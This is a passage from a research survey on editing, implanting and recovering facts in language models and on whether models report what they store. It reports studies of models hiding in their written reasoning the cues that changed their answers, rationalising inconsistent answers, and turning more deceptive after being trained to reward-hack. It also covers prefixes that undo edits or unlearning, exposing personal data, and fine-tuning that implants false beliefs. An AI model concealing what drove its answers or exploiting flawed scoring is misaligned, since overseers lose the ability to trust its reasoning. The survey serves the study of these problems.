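KL measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the model before the edit, and β sets how much this difference counts. The middle term penalises removing more than 10% of the weights. The last term reaches zero once "radium" is e³ (about 20) times as likely as "krypton".

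For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others covering the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they applied 1,000 edits at once, masked only the last edited layer, and tested the mask on another 1,000. The table shows the results for the unseen edits.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer more likely than the new one | Top answer same as before the edit |
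|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer was more likely than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. On ten relations absent from the training set, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in LLaMA-3.2, so the mask is not completely general.

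### Overattention

Holmov and colleagues attribute the success of edits to *overattention*. In their explanation, the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal to the residual stream, and attention in later layers brings so much of it to the final position that "krypton" scores higher than "radium".

They tested this by measuring how much each layer contributes to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the MLP contribution at the edited layer from 0.13 to 4.55, and large attention contributions followed. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changed less, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these peaks in both models, while most later MLP contributions stayed close to the unedited model's.

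The evidence is clearer in GPT-2 XL, where edited answers had an average probability of 0.87. In LLaMA-3.2 the average was only about 0.0002, although this was several times the average for the original answers before editing. The measurements also cover only what attention layers contribute to the answer, which doesn't establish how much they attend to Curie's name. A head can contribute more without attending more if the information it reads has become stronger. Wang and colleagues found that attention weights increased after edits, but they were studying how edits unintentionally affect other subjects.

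In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits therefore seem to depend on the masked weights, but more than a third succeeded without them. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, since any damage to the layer might make it harder to edit.

### What a restored answer shows

The mask is trained to restore old answers, so the return of "radium" doesn't necessarily mean that the edit left the fact untouched. One mask can't store a separate answer for each of 1,700 unseen edits, so the answers must come from the model, but this doesn't show which part of the model supplies them.

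In GPT-2 XL, the weights the mask sets to zero had changed during editing only about a tenth as much as the average weight, so most of the edit is still there. Holmov and colleagues also tried deleting the layer's largest weights without training a mask. Removing about 40% of them in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in LLaMA-3.2, reversed most edits and worked far better than restoring the same weights to their values from before the edit.

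If "radium" came mainly from the edited layer, the old values should help more than zeros. A more natural explanation is that other layers also supply "radium", and their contribution determines the answer when the edited layer is disrupted. In that case, the fact survives elsewhere in the model, but the edited layer may no longer contain it.

A method that never sees an old answer avoids the problem of training on the desired result. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, ordered from largest to smallest:

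W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies a column of numbers by a row of numbers, and σ gives its size. ROME's update has the same form and is large, so it should appear mostly in the first few terms. In GPT-2 XL, the first term was almost parallel to the update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The similarity was lower in newer models, where the edit was spread over several terms.

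Deleting up to 15 of the largest terms restored the original next token for about 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the edited answer remained in only 6% of cases and about 14% of the outputs were neither the old answer nor the new one, so deletion removed the edit more often than it recovered the original fact.

Later training can also remove an edit without restoring the original fact. In an example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an edit changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". This looks more like the model filling a gap with a common answer than recovering a stored fact.

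Although a single mask can reverse edits together, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, shrank chosen entries within the largest terms to reverse some edits while keeping others. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, this method preserved the edited model's answers for 74% of the facts that were supposed to stay edited, compared with 21% when the largest terms were deleted outright. Edits that depend on shared weights can therefore be partly separable, at least when there are not too many of them.

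### Undoing an edit with a prefix

A prefix that never mentions the fact can also reverse an edit without changing the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 edits whose old answers they knew, then used it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the unedited model's top answer in 80.1% of cases. A prefix made of ordinary text tokens, which a user could paste into a prompt, restored it in 49.0%.

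Here context again overrides a fact, but this time it is the edited one. The same method also increased the share of correct answers from *unedited* models by an average of 53.9% relative to normal prompting. Some of the recovery may therefore come from better recall in general, which would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they can't readily produce.

### Where the old answer comes back

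Xie and colleagues call it *superficial editing* when an edit passes the usual tests but reverts after a suitable prefix. Such prefixes weaken the new answer at the subject's name and also let later attention layers bring in the old one.

To find the heads responsible for the reversion, the researchers applied the model's final scoring step to each head's output. They then turned off every head that gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT, the old answer's average probability fell from 58% to 32% and the new answer's rose from 12% to 26%. These heads cause part of the reversion, but even with them off, the old answer remained more likely than the new one in both models.

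Xie and colleagues then split each head's output into separate directions and kept the 10% that most supported the old answer. In one late Llama head, these directions alone put the old answer among the top five tokens in 73% of cases and the new answer in about 2%. Part of this gap is expected, because they chose the directions for their support of the old answer. Removing the directions while the model runs is better evidence, and it lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

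These results are compatible with overattention. Late attention layers may carry information about both "radium" and "krypton". The strong signal from the edited layer would then determine which one the model outputs, unless a prefix weakens that signal.

### Effects on facts that nobody edited

Edits can also change how a model uses documents about unrelated subjects. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (September 2026), Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 unedited facts that it had answered correctly and confidently before the edits. Each question came with a passage that either agreed with the model's original answer or contradicted it with a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a claim backed by unsupported authority.

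For a contradicting passage, Anand measured

margin = ln p(passage's answer) − ln p(remembered answer)

A positive margin means the model favours the passage. Before editing, the margins varied widely between facts. After editing, their spread on false claims fell by 36% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and by 38% with MEMIT. The average margin can hide this change because some margins rise while others fall.

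A narrower spread is harmful only if the model also becomes less reliable when its margin is large. Anand therefore ranked the decisions by margin and plotted the error rate as the model answered more questions, starting with its most confident answers. The area under this curve is a kind of average error, and lower is better.

| Change to the model | MMLU score | Spread of margins compared with before | Increase in the area |
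|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Random noise of the same size as the LoRA edits | 62.5% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 LoRA edits, cautious settings | 62.8% | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.5% | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.3% | – | 0.088 |

General damage to the model does not fully explain why these decisions got worse. Even random noise that ruined its MMLU score harmed them slightly less than either editing method did. The two methods also had opposite effects, with LoRA making the model more likely to stick to its own answer and MEMIT making it more likely to accept the passage.

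As a control, Anand repeated the edits with the new answers shuffled between facts, so that each edit taught the wrong one. At 100 edits with more aggressive LoRA settings, the shuffled edits caused the same loss of spread as the real ones, and Anand set those results aside as an artefact of fine-tuning. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled version destroyed the model, so it could not serve as a control for the main results. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that forcing in any 1,000 new answers would have a similar effect.

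When the model had to answer from retrieved documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits. The test was harsh because every question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document. Accuracy also fell in Mistral-7B, but the size of the drop varied more than threefold depending on the order of the edits.

### Training on documents about a false fact

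*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model on thousands of invented documents instead of changing one association at a time. The documents, which include articles and textbook passages, treat a claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and with system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

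They judged the *depth* of an implanted belief in three ways:

- *Generality*: does the model use the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly? A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- *Robustness*: does the claim survive a warning that the model's training included something false, a request to find errors in a text that repeats the claim, or a debate with another model?
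- *Internal representation*: do simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors treat the claim like a true statement?

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The comparison put it at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits, but making more edits per claim didn't help. The effects of system prompts carried over to related tasks but mostly didn't hold up when challenged. Training on documents produced general and robust effects for most claims, and longer reasoning hardly weakened them in Qwen3-32B.

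The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A claim's plausibility to the base model explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

Standard classifiers labeled most of the implanted claims true and the original facts false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter classifiers to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, this time in Llama 3.1 8B. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The classifiers may be detecting the unusual style of the invented documents, so catching a claim doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats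 it as false.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a belief can pass such tests without replacing the underlying associations. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that described *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The model then expressed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. But when further training taught it to exploit faulty coding tests, it also became more deceptive and harmful in unrelated situations, even more so than a model that had never seen the documents. An instruction in the training prompt that called reward hacking acceptable did prevent this wider effect.

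The documents could create a new association. The model was trained on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After it then learned to exploit the tests, it reasoned this way about ethical questions much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, the method adds associations more easily than it overrides existing ones. They tested one model and one kind of training, and a view about acceptable behaviour may be harder to replace than a fact such as who discovered an element.

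*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found an even shallower change. Fine-tuning on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour in practical tasks. Whether an edit appears to have worked therefore depends heavily on the test. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, and that a method can change some of them without changing the others.

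### Correcting or removing facts about real people

Correcting a fact is less demanding than removing one. If a person has changed employer, the old employer can remain somewhere in the weights as long as the model reliably gives the new one. Training on invented documents should suit such corrections, because the new claim is plausible. However, Slocum and colleagues found that this training also made models bring up the implanted subject when answering loosely related questions. Mixing in web pages and marking the invented documents with a tag reduced this but did not eliminate it. Someone who has had an error about their criminal record corrected may not want the model to mention the subject more often.

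The same method can implant falsehoods about people. One test claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, when he had in fact joined it. Plausible claims about recent events, like this one, were among the easiest to implant.

Baser and colleagues list removing personal information among the uses of editing, but an edit that replaces someone's home address may leave the real one recoverable. An attacker could train a mask or prefix on other edits with known answers, then apply it to that person without already knowing the address. Youssef and colleagues also trained models to work out an edit's new answer from the changed weights alone, with 91 to 99% accuracy for ROME, so the edit itself may attract attention.

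These tests used facts from standard benchmarks, and many of those facts probably appear repeatedly in training data. A model may have fewer ways to recall a private address that appeared only once, and there seems to be no direct test of whether such an address would be as easy to recover after an edit.

Training a model to withhold information, known as *unlearning*, can fail in a similar way. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to stop giving information about 50 targets, then searched for strings of text that would bring it back. They found 50 successful cases covering 26 of the 50 targets. Late attention heads were again involved, and removing the directions in these heads that most supported the old answer lowered its average probability from 54% to 29%. Xie and colleagues kept only the successful cases, so these results don't measure how often the information returns.

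A test of removal should therefore try to recover the information both for people whose details a developer tried to remove and for similar people whose details the model never saw. Suppose a prefix produces the right home city for 40% of the first group and 30% of the second. Most of the correct answers for the first group would then be guesses, and only the 10-point difference would be evidence that the model still stores the details.

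## Whether a model reports what it has stored

Suppose a user pastes in a travel article that wrongly puts the Colosseum in Spain, then asks which country it is in. A model that answers "Spain" may still have "Italy" stored. Whether its answer is faithful depends on whether it is supposed to report what the article says or what the model has stored.

- "Italy" is *true to stored knowledge*, because the model gives the same answer without the article.
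- "Spain" is *true to the text*, because that is what the article claims.
- "Spain, according to your article" is also *open about what decided the answer*. So is "Italy, although your article disagrees".

The task determines which of these the user wants, as with the false statement about Poland's capital. If the article describes Madrid but never mentions the Colosseum, the answer "Spain" neither matches what the model has stored nor has support in the text. An explanation about Roman architecture would also leave out the paragraph that caused the answer.

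An answer can be faithful to what a model has stored and still be false, because the model may have stored a falsehood. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites a distinction that Evans and colleagues (2021) drew between an answer that is untrue and one that doesn't match what the model internally "believes". Such a mismatch doesn't require an intention to deceive, since failed retrieval can also produce it.

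### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *HACK*'s predecessor, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) measured how often models get a question wrong despite knowing the answer. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trivia questions from two public collections. Each model answered each question six times, after three worked examples, and an answer counted as known if the model was right all six times. They then asked the questions with known answers again, with different text before each question. The table gives the percentage of known answers that became wrong, as a range across the three models.

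| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Request written in the voice of an invented person | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| Story about a weak student who only needs to pass | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

When instructed to be accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Nothing in those prompts suggested the wrong answer, so the effect is more like that of the unrelated sentence about computers than that of mentioning Honda.

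The first three rows are so similar that the content of the added text seems to matter little. Those prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which could explain some of the errors.

The models probably came close to answering many of the lost questions correctly. When Simhi and colleagues added another instruction to be factual, the models recovered 9 to 51% of the lost answers, but correctly answered at most 3.2% of the questions they had never got right. Even where the prompt already contained almost the same instruction, adding it again recovered 17 to 34% of the lost answers. The much lower rate on the never-right questions is good evidence that the six-answer test separates errors made despite knowledge from errors caused by missing knowledge.

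*HACK* confirms the contrast without changing the prompt. The researchers shifted the outputs of 48 attention heads towards their average for correct answers. On TriviaQA, this recovered 13 to 21% of the known answers and 5 to 7% of the others. In a separate test with ordinary requests for help, which human raters judged to be neutral, the models still failed to give 4 to 11% of the known answers.

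However, 9 to 43% of such errors in *HACK* came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) found that instruction tuning made errors more confident. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. The confident errors also tended to recur across prompts. In Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. A system that withholds only uncertain answers would still output these errors.

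In many cases, the right answer seems never to reach the position where the model makes its prediction. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same facts in different wordings and compared the prompts that worked with those that failed. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked for his professional field it replied that this was not clear. They then applied the model's final scoring step to the vectors in earlier layers. At the most favourable layer, the right answer ranked first in 78% of the successful prompts and 31% of the failed ones, averaged over relations. So in some failures the right answer ranked first at an earlier layer, and later layers suppressed it. About half of the errors they sorted by hand named a wrong entity,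 and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies.

### Models trained to be wrong for "Bob"

A model can also give systematically wrong answers while the right ones remain available internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced this behaviour by fine-tuning eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". Under one such rule, a city counted as being in the northern hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich.

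The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal vectors, to identify correct answers in prompts about Alice. They tested the probes on prompts about Bob. Probes on the middle layers mostly gave the correct answers, whereas a probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have given Bob's wrong answers.

To measure this, Mallen and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They calculated

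share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the probe was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. Without the change in difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

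There is less evidence about named entities than these averages suggest. On the hemisphere questions, the method that did best overall recovered 92% in the hardest test. But the models barely learned Bob's errors about capitals and authors. The floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93 for capitals, and both were 0.64 for authors, so there was almost nothing to recover.

The models were trained to make all of these errors, and it is debatable whether the errors are false reports. The entity questions have the form "Does Bob think that…", so a wrong answer about the hemisphere can be a correct description of Bob. With the same probing method, the amount recovered was 76% when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights and 69% when it trained the whole model. The experiment shows that a model can still hold a true answer when it outputs a false one, but not that this happens with ordinary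 errors.

### False answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether its answer is true. If they are right, a lie detector can't always read the truth inside a model and compare it with the output.

The main example is Obama's birthplace, where a model that answers "Chicago" is wrong but relies on a real association. By contrast, a model that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in "Portland" may have nothing stored about her.

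Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly, with associated errors on 1,406 and unassociated errors on 7,381.

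The associated errors followed almost the same path through the model as correct answers. By layer 25, the final-position vectors for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in both groups, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors for unassociated errors stayed more similar, at about 0.5, because less information about the subject had reached them.

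This similarity defeats most detectors. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Associated errors: Llama / Mistral | Unassociated errors: Llama / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's name | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
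| Probability of the answer | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.84 |

Training the model to refuse has the same problem. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions in that group.

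An overall detection score can hide a weakness on the subjects people ask about most. For the most popular subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular, the figures were 1% and 94%.

Some of the similarity follows from the definition, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much they depended on the name. Their measurements at other points in the model are better evidence. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the final vector seems to carry a little information about truth.

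More importantly, they didn't test whether the model had also stored the right answer. If it had stored "Honolulu", then "Chicago" overrode that fact, and a probe might still find it. If it hadn't, there was no right answer for "Chicago" to override or for a probe to find. A lie detector that looks for a mismatch between what a model says and what it has stored can only work in the first case. The features that mark a name as familiar are similarly limited because they can be active when the answer is wrong, as they were for Karpathy.

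This may also explain why other detectors look better. Jiang, Qi and colleagues detected 88% of errors from how the output token's probability rose through the layers. But in most of the errors they studied, the fact had not surfaced, so many of those errors may have resembled the unassociated kind. Simhi and colleagues gave a classifier the harder task of separating correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. It was right about half the time with the milder prompts, compared with a third for guessing.

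Errors caused by a contextual cue might be easier to catch than the error about Obama. When an added sentence mentioning Honda leads a model to call a French film Japanese, the answer depends more on that sentence than on the film's name. A detector that measures dependence on the name could flag such an error, but Cheang and colleagues' prompts contained no added context.

### Reading a text about familiar things

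A model's stored knowledge can also interfere when it should answer from a text. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept totals and the order of events consistent, so each question needed the same reasoning in every version. A model that relied only on the text should do equally well on the original and the altered versions.

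All nine models did worse on the invented versions. The table shows five of them, and its last column covers only reasoning questions whose answer had changed.

| Model | Accuracy on real documents | Accuracy on invented versions | Errors that repeated the real-world answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
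| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 3.2% |

The paper's headline result, a 15.7-point drop, comes from one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one type of question. The more general result is small in absolute terms, though Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Memory may help models with the real documents, because a model that already knows the real answer has a second way to reach it, which the invented version removes. This seems more likely than models ignoring the invented text and reciting what they remember, which the last column is evidence against. If the drop came only from unfamiliar names making the text harder to read, accuracy should also fall on questions whose answer stays the same in both versions. On reasoning questions of that kind, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. Where the answer changed, all nine did,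 by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Documents with only some of their details replaced come closer to testing distortion, because they attach false facts to entities the model knows. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the documents became fully invented. This suggests that conflict with stored knowledge itself lowers accuracy somewhat, although a half-altered document may also be odder to read than an unaltered or fully invented one.

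More reasoning did not remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B's overall gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at high effort, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

### Does the written reasoning mention the cue?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers hope to supervise them by reading it. That works only if the reasoning includes what decided the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the standard test for this to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put misleading cues in prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written explanations.

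In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of hint in exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Young reports that in those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 exam questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% in Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and answers suggested by a user 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

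The higher figures may reflect differences in classification method rather than progress since 2025. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

An AI assistant may find cues in an email or web page that it retrieves with a software tool, as well as in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources in 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The cues revealed the user's preferences, such as political leanings. Some stated the preference outright, while others required the model to infer it from material such as a browsing history.

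The test was stricter than looking for a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. In all 15 models, reasoning did so less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same text came from the user, and less often when the preference was implicit. The researchers also calculated how often a model follows a cue without recording the decision:

undisclosed rate = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

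If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, the undisclosed rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's messages. Asking models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the difference in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the undisclosed rate rose for cues in the user's messages.

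These rates probably include some answers that the cue didn't cause. Each question had two sides, so a model could agree with the user for other reasons. In that case, reasoning that left out the user's preference would be accurate. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but a single answer without the cue isn't enough to rule out other causes.

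### When the reasoning itself contains the wrong fact

These planted-cue tests use exam questions and personal preferences, so they don't directly measure disclosure when a cue overrides a stored fact about a named entity. The closest test that uses such facts, from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), has no planted cue. Models were asked 4,834 pairs of opposite questions about places, films and other entities, such as whether river A is south of river B and whether river B is south of river A. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair.

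They flagged a pair if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Of three models that are now old, GPT-4o-mini met both criteria on 13.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04% when it could reason at length.

In one common pattern, the model changed its facts between a question and its reverse. For example, it gave a film different release dates, so that each chain of reasoning supported its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret this as the model justifying an answer it was already inclined to give, and they found signs of that inclination in its internal vectors before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording may instead have changed which date the model recalled. That would fit Lehmann and colleagues' finding that the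 order in which two rivers are named strongly affects which one a model calls longer.

The difference matters for disclosure. If a cue acts during recall, the reasoning may state a wrong fact and then draw a valid conclusion from it. Given a prompt that mentions Honda, a model could write that *A Secret* is a Japanese film and conclude that its language is Japanese. Nothing in that reasoning is hidden in the usual sense, but a reader could not tell that the mention of Honda had influenced it.

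Researchers could test this directly with films whose language the model gives correctly when the question is worded in several ways. They would put either the Honda sentence or a neutral one before the question. Where only the Honda sentence changes the answer to "Japanese", they would check whether the model's reasoning mentions Honda and whether it misstates the film's origin. They could then remove the Honda sentence, keep the written reasoning and let the model answer again. If it still answered "Japanese", the false statement in the reasoning would be enough to cause the error.
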